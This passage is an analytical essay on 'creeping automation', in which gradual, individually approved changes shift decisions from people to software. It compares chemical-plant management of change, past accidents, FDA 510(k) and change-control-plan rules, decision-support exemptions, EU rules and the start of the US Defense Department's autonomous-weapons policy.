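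Under this approach, the invented hospital would have to assess its cut in nursing posts as a safety change before making it. The six software changes would need a similar assessment, because the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, applies the same thinking to the organisational effects of new technology in *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020).

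The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004) contains a useful test for the staffing cut. It extends a method for assessing control-room staffing to automated plant. The method considers whether a company has enough people for abnormal and emergency situations as well as for normal operations. Automation can reduce the work on an ordinary day without reducing the number of people needed when it fails. The hospital cut posts because workload had fallen, but the workload on ordinary days doesn't show how many people it needs in an emergency.

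All of this guidance works best when someone plans a reorganisation, and it does little about habits that shift without one.

### What slips past

Key Programme 4, an inspection programme for ageing oil and gas platforms run by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reported in 2014 that operators had insufficient systems for dealing with creeping change. In *Creeping Changes*, Goff, Wilday and Holroyd (2015) define this as small changes that add up to a significant one without anyone carrying out a hazard study, because each is so gradual. All three worked at HSE's laboratory, which had supported the programme.

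An earlier round of inspections found physical arrangements that nobody would have approved on a new platform. On one installation, the shelter meant to protect workers from fire for up to an hour had corroded until it could no longer support its own weight, and someone had propped it up on blocks. Elsewhere, a scaffolding pole stood directly in front of a nozzle that was supposed to spray a pressure vessel during a fire.

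People from the industry told Goff and colleagues that creeping change does most harm where clear performance standards are missing, for example where nobody has set a limit for acceptable corrosion. They also complained that manufacturers don't always tell users about design changes until the users need a spare part. They warned that changes that have each passed through management of change (MOC) can interact, so creeping change can occur even when every individual change was approved.

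### Nimrod XV230

These engineers most often cite the loss of an aircraft. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 was supporting ground troops over Helmand province in Afghanistan. According to the industry magazine The Chemical Engineer, smoke and flames appeared at 11:11, about ninety seconds after the plane had finished refuelling in the air. It exploded at 11:17, killing all fourteen people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel had leaked or overflowed and caught fire.

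Leaks rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to around 40 a year, according to Goff and colleagues. (The magazine attributes the whole rise to XV230, but 40 a year is more plausible for a fleet.) The design was supposed to tolerate leaks, which engineers regarded as inevitable in large old aircraft. They handled each leak as a separate event, and nobody analysed the trend.

Handling the leaks separately hid the problem because the count grew too slowly to notice from one year to the next. A steady rise from 10 leaks a year to 40 over 23 years is growth of about 6% annually. In the final year the count would go from roughly 38 to 40, while chance alone, if leaks occur independently of one another, typically makes two such years differ by about nine. An engineer who compared each year with the one before would have seen nothing unusual. Compared with 1983, however, the count would have doubled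 by the mid-1990s, and the gap would have been nearly twice the typical chance variation. By 2006 it would have been more than four times. An engineer who used 1983 as a fixed baseline could have questioned the increase a decade before the crash.

The aircraft had also changed in larger steps. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, traced design flaws to the addition of a hot-air duct around 1969, a further duct around 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment around 1989. Together, these additions put very hot pipework close to places that leaking or overflowing fuel could reach.

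The Nimrod had even had a full assessment of sorts, in the form of a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The review described this one as a tick-box exercise by people who assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". This is a problem for review triggers, which can force an assessment but can't make the assessors question whether the system is safe. The review also found that responsibility for airworthiness, once held by a chief engineer, had spread across many people, much as responsibility for AI is spread in the hospitals that ASTP surveyed.

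### Why people stop noticing

Sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, and identified a pattern she called the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation grow so used to departures from their own safety rules that they stop seeing them as departures. Each time nothing bad happens, it seems more likely to them that the rule was too strict.

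The loss of the shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts in 2003 followed the same course. The designers had intended that no ice or debris would come off at launch, but foam insulation came off the fuel tank on 65 of the 79 flights for which photographs exist. NASA staff at first considered this dangerous, but after enough safe landings they came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. Eventually a foam strike damaged Columbia's wing, and hot gases entered it on re-entry. NASA, too, had not done an adequate trend analysis.

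The London Underground had recorded about 800 small fires before the 1987 fire at King's Cross station, which killed 31 people. No escalator fire had killed anyone until then, and staff regarded fires as an occupational hazard.

At Texas City, operators overfilled a distillation column, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. The same unit had released vapour clouds at least six times in the previous ten years. Managers had certified the procedures as complete and current, although they were out of date and staff treated them as guidance. The annual certification in the OSHA standard is meant to prevent this. Many of the dead were in temporary trailers near the column. Goff and colleagues count the trailers as a creeping change, but the company had been putting trailers in that area during maintenance for 30 years, so it is hard to see what changed gradually. A risky practice that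 began all at once and then went unquestioned seems to be a different problem. A term that covers it along with corrosion, staff turnover and workplace culture risks fitting every accident in hindsight.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account of the pressure behind such cases in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within three boundaries. If the work crosses the first, the organisation loses too much money. If it crosses the second, staff have too much to do, and if it crosses the third, an accident becomes likely. Managers push the work away from the financial boundary and workers push it away from the workload boundary. Both tend to move it towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest to see. Several layers of protection make that boundary even harder to see, because a person who weakens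 one layer usually sees no consequence. Rasmussen expected these pressures to persist, so he proposed making the accident boundary visible and teaching people to work near it.

The emergency department fits this description fairly well. Accepting the suggested score saves the nurse effort and the hospital money, and on most days the lack of a second check makes no difference.

### Closer relatives of creeping automation

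Most of these accidents involve warnings that people tolerated, so they differ from creeping automation, which consists largely of improvements that people wanted. *Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020) describes two cases that are more like creeping automation.

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. Earlier ferries had doors that lifted, so the captain could see from the bridge whether they were open. A newer design opened sideways, out of his sight, and the change never went through an MOC process. Several captains had asked for indicator lights but did not get them. The captain still had the authority to decide when to sail, but he had lost his means of checking the doors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the new door design had lowered E, and no rule about who gives the order to sail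 would have revealed this.

The other case is a refinery fire in 2000 that injured nobody. Fitters had installed a pipe connection incorrectly in the 1950s. Later modifications removed a valve and left the pipework around the connection without enough support. Then the unit became unreliable, so staff shut it down and restarted it more often. In the eleven weeks before the fire, they attempted 19 start-ups, and only seven succeeded. The repeated stress probably broke the connection. Missing support would matter much less in a unit that seldom restarts, so a reviewer who considered only the valve's removal could reasonably have thought it minor.

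It is hard to tell from accidents how often MOC fails, because investigators don't count the changes that went well. The most relevant figures come from HSE's guide to control-system failures, *Out of Control*, which analysed 34 incidents. Changes made after the system entered service were the main cause of about 20% of them, and poor initial specification was the main cause of 44%. The sample is small and much older than today's AI. Still, the 44% matters for the replacement-in-kind exemption, which assumes the original specification was right.

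### A workshop for finding creeping change

After Key Programme 4, the Energy Institute commissioned HSE's laboratory to develop a way of looking for accumulated changes, called creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID). *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes a workshop of engineers from several disciplines, managers, and the operators and maintenance staff who know how the equipment actually behaves. A chair, preferably someone with no direct involvement in the site, takes them through a list of keywords and questions, and a scribe records possible problems and assigns follow-up actions. The chair also has to make sure junior staff can speak freely in front of their managers.

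The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) suggests allowing a day for a typical study, compared with several days or weeks for updating a HAZOP. It recommends making the workshop part of regular reviews, but a company could also hold one early if "many or compound changes have been noted". That is close to a trigger for cumulative change, but it doesn't specify how many changes are enough or who should note them.

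The energy company Centrica hosted three trials. At a gas-fired power station, the team spent half a day on the whole site and half a day on one ageing piece of equipment. It spent a day on a single module at an onshore gas terminal and a day on the entire site at an offshore gas storage facility. The teams found out-of-date diagrams, unclear roles, a new design with no human-factors input, and a study that had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another post. They dropped numerical risk scores after two trials because the scores added little.

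The most interesting evidence comes from the gas terminal, where the workshop found problems even though the HAZOP was recent. Some of these problems came from changes that staff had made to solve other problems. Otherwise the evidence is thin. The method's developers judged the results themselves and had no comparison group, and finding more problems doesn't necessarily mean having fewer accidents.

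A newer version of the method comes closer to addressing decision authority. Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025) developed it with the energy company E.ON and describe it in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards*. Their prompts cover whether some staff now have more or less responsibility, what proportion of alarms people ignore, and whether changes are concentrated in one part of a system. The team looks back five years, because Holroyd and colleagues thought people could reliably remember that far and not too many would have left.

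At the pilot site, the team learned that someone had moved a fire-system heat detector further from a boiler because the boiler's normal heat kept setting it off. The manufacturer had advised on the new position. The team recognised that the detector might now miss a real fire and called for an independent safety assessment. Everyone involved in the move had been trying to stop false alarms, much like a hospital that turns down an alert because it goes off too often.

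In the E.ON version, the team doesn't discuss a change further if it went through MOC, on the assumption that somebody has already dealt with the risk. That rule would exclude most of the changes in the emergency department, each of which had an approval. In the pilot, however, a separate prompt about whether there had been "lots" of changes led the team to discuss a heat-recovery boiler that had undergone many, all of them approved. The team recommended revalidating the boiler's HAZOP to cover all the changes together.

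E.ON intends to repeat the exercise every five years. It is also considering a short annual questionnaire for high-risk sites, which would show whether a site needs its review sooner.

### Software that changes every month

Some of this would transfer easily to AI. An institution can require a written reason, a named approver and an end date for trials of any technology. It can also adapt the idea of operating limits by listing the decisions that software may make alone and requiring a review before software makes any others. HSE's approach to roles and staffing would bring under review the changes that a technical department never sees.

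The exemption for replacement in kind would be dangerous for AI models. Suppose a specification requires a triage model to be right in 95% of cases, and the supplier replaces it with a version that is also right in 95%. Each makes 50 errors per 1,000 patients. If none of the errors coincide, the new version corrects 50 cases and gets 50 others wrong, and the new errors may all fall on one group of patients. A replacement pump that meets its specification seldom differs this much from the old one. An institution could limit the exemption to updates that don't change the model's behaviour, such as a change of typeface.

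Reviewing a change before it happens also requires knowing about it. A plant decides when to fit a new valve, but a supplier may update an AI model remotely. Unless the buyer can delay a release long enough to test it, MOC can only record changes that have already happened. Training is also difficult to keep up, since few hospitals could retrain a department every month. They would have to limit training to releases that alter somebody's task, and someone would have to identify those releases.

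The five-year interval between revalidations is far too long. If each monthly update moves half a percentage point of decisions to the software, the total reaches 30 points after sixty updates, before anyone has to review the cumulative change. The hospital's 5-point threshold, measured from a fixed baseline, would trigger a review at the eleventh update.

Plants have a better way of choosing an interval for corrosion inspections. The appendix to the OSHA standard refers to inspection schedules based on how fast a material corrodes, with a maximum interval where the rate is unknown. Under the American Petroleum Institute's code for pressure vessels, engineers divide the thickness a wall can still safely lose by the thickness it loses each year, and generally inspect within half the resulting time. A wall with 4 millimetres to spare that loses 0.2 millimetres a year has 20 years left, so an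 inspection is due within ten. If a hospital allows a shift of 5 points and measures a shift of half a point a month, the same calculation gives it ten months, with a review due within five. At the 3.3 points a month implied by OpenAI's figures for its shorter research tasks, the review would be due within about three weeks.

Corrosion is usually slow, but a single software release can shift authority overnight. A schedule based on last year's rate would miss that shift, so the institution would still have to check each significant release when it arrives.

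## When must a changed medical device be reviewed again?

Makers of medical devices already have to check every release. In the United States, most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a premarket notification, called a 510(k). The maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate, and the FDA clears it. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) if the maker later plans a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change in its intended use. The maker can't sell the changed version until the FDA clears it.

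The word "could" makes the regulation stricter than it looks. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the FDA's non-binding guidance on the regulation, advises makers to assess the risk before they run their routine tests. If an update could have a significant effect, good test results don't remove the duty to submit. Improvements count as well as harms, so a change meant to significantly improve patients' outcomes probably needs a new 510(k). In the earlier example, a better release of a triage tool led a nurse to check it a quarter as often. If that tool were a regulated device, the release might well come before the FDA, but reviewers would look at whether the tool had improved rather than at what the nurse would do in response.

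Intended use depends largely on what the maker claims. In FDA's 2017 webinar *Final Guidances on Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, staff gave two examples of changes that need a new clearance: making a single-use device reusable and selling a prescription device without a prescription. A maker would presumably also need a new clearance to relabel a tool that assists a doctor's reading of a scan as one that replaces it. If doctors start accepting the tool's reading as final, the maker hasn't changed anything, so it has nothing to submit.

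### Questions for a software change

The 2017 guidance has a flowchart for the maker to follow. If the maker answers yes to either of the first two questions, it normally doesn't need a new 510(k) and keeps a record of its reasoning. It normally does need one if it answers yes to any of the other questions.

| Question | If yes | One of the FDA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the change solely for cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Record | Encrypting a settings file and adding a passcode for remote users |
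| 2. Does it solely return the device to the specification of the last cleared version? | Record | Stopping software from cutting off part of a specimen's barcode |
| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't effectively control? | New 510(k) | Adding a new measurement to a brain-activity monitor |
| 3b. Does it create, alter or require a safeguard against significant harm? | New 510(k) | Splitting a drug pump's blockage alarm in two, to show where the blockage is |
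| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance? | New 510(k) | Changing the algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms |

Significant harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. The maker should judge the severity of the harm before taking any safeguards into account. Software failures tend to be systematic, so a maker often can't estimate how likely one is. In that case, the FDA wants the assessment to rest on severity alone.

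Question 2 resembles the replacement-in-kind exemption for chemical plants but is narrower, because it covers only repairs that return the device to its specification. The FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same. So a new AI model that matches the old one's accuracy but makes different errors might still need a review.

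In one of the FDA's examples, software takes over a check from operators. A laboratory analyser sometimes receives a specimen whose identification code contains an invalid character. Operators used to check the result record to decide whether the code was valid. In the new version, the software detects the bad code, withholds the result, warns the operator and logs the event. The FDA says the maker should submit a new 510(k), even though the manual check had been adequate, because the update automates a safeguard and a failure could lose or swap a patient's results.

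This works because the operator's check was one of the device's listed safeguards. The flowchart has no question about whether software has taken over a decision. Automating a human step that isn't in the maker's risk file triggers a review only if the change creates a serious risk or could significantly affect performance. The second nurse's check in the emergency department is the hospital's own safeguard, so it might not appear in any supplier's file.

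Two examples about a surgical robot show when a change needs a new submission. The robot stops if its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. In the first example, the maker lets the instrument's tip move further before the robot stops, and needs a new 510(k) even though it analyzed the wider limit and found it safe. In the second, the maker calculates the movement more accurately and keeps the original limit. The robot then makes fewer false stops, each of which required the surgeon to press an override button to continue. Under question 3b, this change doesn't need a submission. I think that is right for safety, but the change also removes occasions when the surgeon had to decide whether to go on.

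Screen layout gets even less attention. A capsule that patients swallow takes pictures of the gut, which a doctor reviews in a summary window. The maker increases the number of pictures on screen from two to four. The FDA treats this as a change the maker only needs to record, since the pictures are just as sharp and the doctor can get through more of them. The image specification doesn't show whether doctors miss more when they look at four pictures at a time, because that depends on the doctor.

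### Compared with the last cleared device

The guidance's rule on cumulative changes is its most useful part for creeping automation. A manufacturer can make many changes without a new 510(k), but each time it should compare the device with a fixed baseline, the version in its most recent clearance, which the guidance calls the original device. It should submit a new 510(k) when the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the threshold.

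Suppose the FDA cleared a bedside monitor that sounds an alarm within 10 seconds of a dangerous fall in a patient's oxygen. The maker then releases ten updates to filter out false alarms, and each one delays the alarm by another half-second. After the tenth, the alarm can take 15 seconds, and a maker that follows the guidance has to judge the full five-second delay rather than the last half-second.

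Two further principles limit change splitting. A maker that changes several things at once should assess them both separately and together. When it submits a new 510(k), it should also describe earlier changes that didn't require one, if they concern features that the first 510(k) would have covered. For example, it should include a reworded warning but not a new resistor on a circuit board.

The device rule allows small changes without outside review but requires the maker to assess their combined effect every time. The American rule for chemical plants does almost the opposite, requiring a review of each small change but no review of the combined effect until the five-year revalidation. The device rule is better designed for a long series of minor software updates.

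It doesn't set a numerical threshold for review, however. The hospital's invented rule had a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the regulation uses "significantly" and "major", words that the FDA acknowledges it and the makers sometimes interpret differently. One maker might submit when the monitor's alarm is two seconds late, while another might never submit. The total also covers only changes to the device. If hospitals cut staff because the monitor has fewer false alarms, the maker's comparison won't capture the full change in the patients' situation.

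### The maker decides

The maker applies this test to its own product. If it decides against a new 510(k), it records why in a note, often called a letter to file, and can release the change. The FDA doesn't receive a copy, but its inspectors can ask for the records during a visit. A separate quality regulation requires makers to keep them. A revised quality regulation, based on an international standard, took effect on 2 February 2026, according to a cover note since added to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the companion guidance on non-software changes.

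This division of labour makes sense because the maker knows the product best and the law requires the FDA to use the least burdensome way of establishing equivalence. If every patch needed clearance, security fixes would wait behind new products, and reviewers would have less time for important changes. The webinar's speakers presented the policy as a way to involve the agency only when necessary.

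The FDA has no running total of the changes that makers record only in their own files, so it can't easily tell that a device has had forty updates since clearance, or that several competitors have moved the same step from clinicians to software. A maker also has a commercial reason to judge a change insignificant, because a new submission delays the sale, and this can bias even an honest judgement. Nobody outside the company is likely to notice unless an inspector happens to pick that file or patients are harmed.

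The FDA has tried to define the threshold almost since Congress created the system in 1976. It issued its first full guidance on 10 January 1997. In July 2011 it proposed a replacement, but device makers objected that they would have to submit far more often. Congress ordered the agency to withdraw the draft in July 2012, which left the 1997 guidance in place. The FDA held a public meeting in 2013, published new drafts in August 2016 and finished both current guidances on 25 October 2017. At a webinar, staff said that feedback had consistently favoured keeping the basic structure of the 1997 guidance. The FDA described the new texts as clarification rather than a significant change of policy, so the system still relied mainly on the maker's own judgement.

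### A redesign sold without clearance

While that argument was going on, a redesigned duodenoscope was spreading infections. A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to reach the ducts of the liver and pancreas. A small lever at its tip steers other instruments, and a wire moves the lever. In older models from the Japanese company Olympus, hospital staff had to clean the channel that held the wire. Olympus sealed the channel in the TJF-Q180V so that they wouldn't need to. The company concluded that the redesign didn't require a new 510(k) and began selling the instrument in the United States in 2010.

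In 2012 doctors at the Erasmus hospital in Rotterdam traced a drug-resistant infection in 22 patients to the new model. They found contamination under the seal, and the outbreak ended after the hospital withdrew the instrument. The FDA told Olympus in 2014 that it should have submitted a 510(k). Olympus submitted one that October and received clearance in January 2016 for a version with a redesigned seal. By then the American model had been on sale for more than five years.

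The same month, Democratic staff on the US Senate's health committee published an investigation of duodenoscopes with sealed channels, made by Olympus and two competitors. They counted at least 25 outbreaks between 2012 and the spring of 2015, with at least 250 infected patients worldwide. The FDA counted about 135 patients in the United States who may have been infected in 2013 and 2014 by reprocessed duodenoscopes of any kind. In December 2018 Olympus agreed to pay $85 million and pleaded guilty to failing to file required reports about infections, but the plea did not cover the missing clearance.

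A review in 2010 might not have prevented any of this. Doctors also linked infections to other companies' duodenoscopes, and the instruments are hard to clean in any design. But with a new 510(k), someone outside the company would have examined the sealed channel and could have asked for evidence that it stayed sealed. Instead, the FDA didn't examine the redesign until after patients had fallen ill.

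The case also resembles creeping automation in that sealing the channel removed a chore that had people dealing with the part that could go wrong. Hospitals had to trust that the seal made cleaning the channel unnecessary.

### Changes approved in advance

An AI model that its maker retrains every few months fits badly into a system built around occasional redesigns. Each retraining could affect performance significantly enough to need its own 510(k). Instead, the maker can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them a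 statutory basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the device law.

A change control plan has three parts, as Vecchione reported in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes the planned modifications, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. For an AI tool that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, the first part might describe retraining on images from more types of scanner. The second would specify the test images and the accuracy that a new version must reach before release. The third would assess the benefits and risks, including the risk that a new version does better overall but worse on children.

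FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for the impact assessment to compare the device after each modification with the device before any modification, and to cover the combined effect of all the modifications. So the FDA considers the total effect before the first change is made, which none of the procedures in the chemical industry requires. The maker must also state whether updates will be the same everywhere or adapt to each site. If they adapt, two hospitals could end up with different versions of the same product.

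The changes in a plan must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. "Improve the model as new data becomes available" would be too vague to test, and turning a tool that assists radiologists into one that reports without them would change its intended use. If a maker wants to make a change outside the plan, or a new version misses its targets, the ordinary test applies. The approach is also spreading. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, covers a document in which an international forum of device regulators explains how other agencies could adopt it.

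These plans are a good way to control cumulative change because someone has to set limits on how far a system may change before there is any pressure to accept the next step. A maker that has promised 92% accuracy on a named test can't quietly settle for 89% because the launch is due. It is also much easier to hold a company to one plan that the FDA has read than to forty separate letters to file.

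A plan covers changes to the device but does little to limit how much clinicians come to rely on it. Suppose the X-ray tool flags 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs and radiologists find 8 of the 10 it misses, so 2 go undetected. The maker then retrains the tool several times under its plan until it flags 96. Radiologists now rarely find a mistake, so they look less carefully at the images the tool has passed. They find only 1 of the 4 collapsed lungs it misses, and 3 go undetected. Every update met its target, yet the combined result is worse than at the start. The radiologists would have to find 2 of the 4 to match the original result.

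Those numbers are invented, and a large enough improvement in the tool will outweigh some loss of attention. A tool that caught 99% of cases would miss only one patient in 100 even if nobody else looked. But a maker could test for the problem by having radiologists read cases with each new version, including cases that the tool gets wrong, and by setting a minimum for the combined performance of the radiologists and the tool. Section 515C lets the FDA attach performance requirements to a plan, and a requirement on combined performance would cover the people as well as the software. However, a laboratory reading test would probably overstate how careful radiologists are in routine work.

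### A chain of clearances

After each new clearance, the maker compares later changes with the newly cleared version, which other companies can also use as a predicate for their own products. To be cleared, a device must be substantially equivalent to its predicate, which requires that it have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the maker must also show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

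A line of devices can therefore become much more automated through small changes. The first product lists possible diagnoses, the second ranks them, the third puts a single diagnosis at the top, and the fourth enters that diagnosis in the record for the doctor to confirm. Each product is similar to the one before, but the fourth is much higher than the first on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, and no reviewer has had to compare the two.

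Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such line in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The implant, which its maker recalled in 2010, went back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger did the same for AI in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023). More than a third of the AI devices they studied, cleared between 2019 and 2021, had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. Adding AI therefore didn't in itself prevent a device from being cleared by comparison with an older one. Those clearances weren't necessarily wrong, since software that measures a tumour may do the same job as an older program by a different method.

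Large increases in autonomy are harder to get authorised. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image, had no suitable predicate, so it had to use De Novo, a separate route for new kinds of device. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a clinical trial. The next company with an autonomous eye test could then use a 510(k), with IDx-DR as its predicate. The system seems to work reasonably well when a company openly makes a large change, and much less well when small changes gradually add up to the same result.

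This baseline arguably moves in a way the invented hospital's fixed baseline did not. Both reset after each review, but the hospital's review was a full assessment of whether the department's present arrangement was acceptable, whereas a 510(k) reviewer mostly asks whether a device is as good as its predicate. The 510(k) review can also be quick. The FDA aims to process a "Special 510(k)", which covers certain changes to a maker's own device, within 30 days instead of the usual 90, according to guidance reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics.

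Congress blocked one version of the chain when it wrote section 515C. If a maker changes a device under a predetermined plan, only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved can be used as a predicate. Without that rule, a company could improve its product for years under a plan and then start the next chain from a version that the FDA had never examined. The same idea could apply more widely, for instance by requiring each 510(k) for decision software to describe which decisions the first device in its line left to people. Current rules don't require that.

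### Software that isn't a device

All of these rules apply only to devices, and since December 2016 a good deal of software that advises clinicians has not been one. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. In short, the software must

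1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heartbeat;
2. work with medical information, such as test results, case notes and clinical guidelines;
3. support or make recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on it.

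The last condition comes closest to a rule about decision authority, because the exemption depends on the professional's ability to judge for themselves. The FDA suggests that makers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it used, how well it performed in studies and what is unknown about the patient. The agency expects automation bias to be worse when there is little time, so it doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the condition. A tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may be exempt, while one that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours is still a device.

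However, the condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do. A clinician who could read the explanation but no longer does is in the same legal position as one who reads every word, so a tool can stay exempt while clinicians go from checking most of its recommendations to checking almost none.

The January 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. The FDA previously considered such software a device. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic and one that drafts the diagnosis in a radiology report from the radiologist's findings, for the radiologist to revise and finalise. The National Law Review pointed out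 that the FDA hadn't explained how it would judge whether an option was the only appropriate one. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual for an agency to make changes this large without first asking for public comment.

The revision sensibly removes a reason for makers to pad a good recommendation with poor alternatives, which are no use to a doctor, just to avoid regulation. But a maker can now go from listing options for the doctor to choose from (level 2 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) to recommending one that the doctor only has to accept (level 4), without the FDA necessarily reviewing either version. The 510(k) rule on cumulative changes doesn't trigger a review, because there is no cleared device to compare with.

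The emergency department's seven changes would fare roughly as follows:

| Change | Who makes it | Probable result under the US device rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summaries of notes | Supplier | No review, if sold for general use with records |
| 2. Suggested urgency score | Supplier | FDA review, because the decision is time-critical |
| 3. Score shown first | Supplier or hospital | A note in the supplier's files, or nothing |
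| 4. List sorted by score | Supplier or hospital | FDA review if the supplier adds the function; nothing if the hospital changes a setting |
| 5. Second check skipped for low scores | Hospital | Nothing |
| 6. Tests ordered unless cancelled | Supplier | FDA review |
| 7. Nursing posts cut | Hospital | Nothing |

The FDA would probably see two or three of the seven changes, including the most obvious transfer, the automatic ordering of tests. It wouldn't see the two that remove human checking, because it regulates products, not hospital rotas. A supplier might dispute several of these rows, and a hospital that builds its own tools would raise further questions.

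### Rating who acts

European rules come closer to naming the transfer itself. In the European Union, makers of the highest-risk devices need approval from their notified body, an independent certifier, before making a change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Devices still sold under certificates from before the current regulation lose that permission if their makers significantly change the design or intended purpose. The EU's coordination group for medical devices has listed software changes that count as significant, including a new way of presenting data and the replacement of a required user input with a closed-loop algorithm, one that acts on its own measurements. The closed-loop item would cover an insulin pump that starts setting doses without waiting for the patient, however accurate the pump is. This list will matter less as the old certificates expire.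 The EU's AI Act has a separate test of "substantial modification".

The FDA is now considering a similar approach for generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, would rate each function by the harm a wrong output could cause and by how independently the software acts. The independence scale has four levels, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. A function would need more evidence as it moved up either scale.

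If the FDA adopted this, a maker would have to state how much its software decides, and a later move up the scale would be easy to identify. But the agency recognises that the levels have no sharp boundaries. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's concern that a chatbot might begin with general information and become more directive during a conversation. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as less directive, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

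The paper also considers medical products that run on another company's general-purpose model, as many new ones do. That company may update the model at any time, so the FDA asks how device makers should detect updates and which changes they could document in their own files. One option is to retest a modified device on the capabilities it had to show before it went on sale, which would serve as another fixed baseline. Innolitics, a consultancy, had earlier proposed rerunning a standard test every night so that a maker would learn of an unannounced update within a day. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but the test is cheap to run and would suit a hospital just as well.

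But Lenz identifies a gap that better testing of updates wouldn't fill. Under the quality regulation, a design change obliges a maker to verify a device again after release, but the performance of generative AI may drift without one. The FDA suggests repeating the tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output and watching for declining performance. It asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch captures one version at one moment. Lenz observes that the FDA has been reluctant to accept that trade-off in practice.

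Monitoring after sale is better suited to detecting reliance than review before sale, because clinicians can't come to depend on a product until they have it. But the methods on the FDA's list mainly examine the software's outputs. A sample of outputs could show that a tool is still right 96% of the time even if radiologists have stopped looking for its errors in the other 4%. Detecting this would require a record of what clinicians do with the outputs, and the hospital is better placed to keep one than the maker. The FDA has asked how to divide the monitoring between hospitals and makers.

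An answer may take a while. The paper isn't even draft guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything in it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Covington says formal policy could be months or years away, and notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but didn't issue the main guidance until years later.

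## When does added autonomy send a weapon back for senior review?

The US Department of Defense requires senior review, meaning approval by top Pentagon officials, for some weapons that choose their own targets. The policy dates from 2012, and the version to consult is the department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*.

The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. That includes operator-supervised weapons, whose attacks a person can stop but doesn't have to approve. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most of today's precision-guided weapons are semi-autonomous.

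The directive requires that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define what is appropriate. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), who had the job of updating the policy in 2022, noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials often cite such a rule even though it doesn't exist. A defence official repeated the misunderstanding in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, and maintained that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

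### Two approvals and four exemptions

A weapon that needs senior review is reviewed twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must all approve it each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

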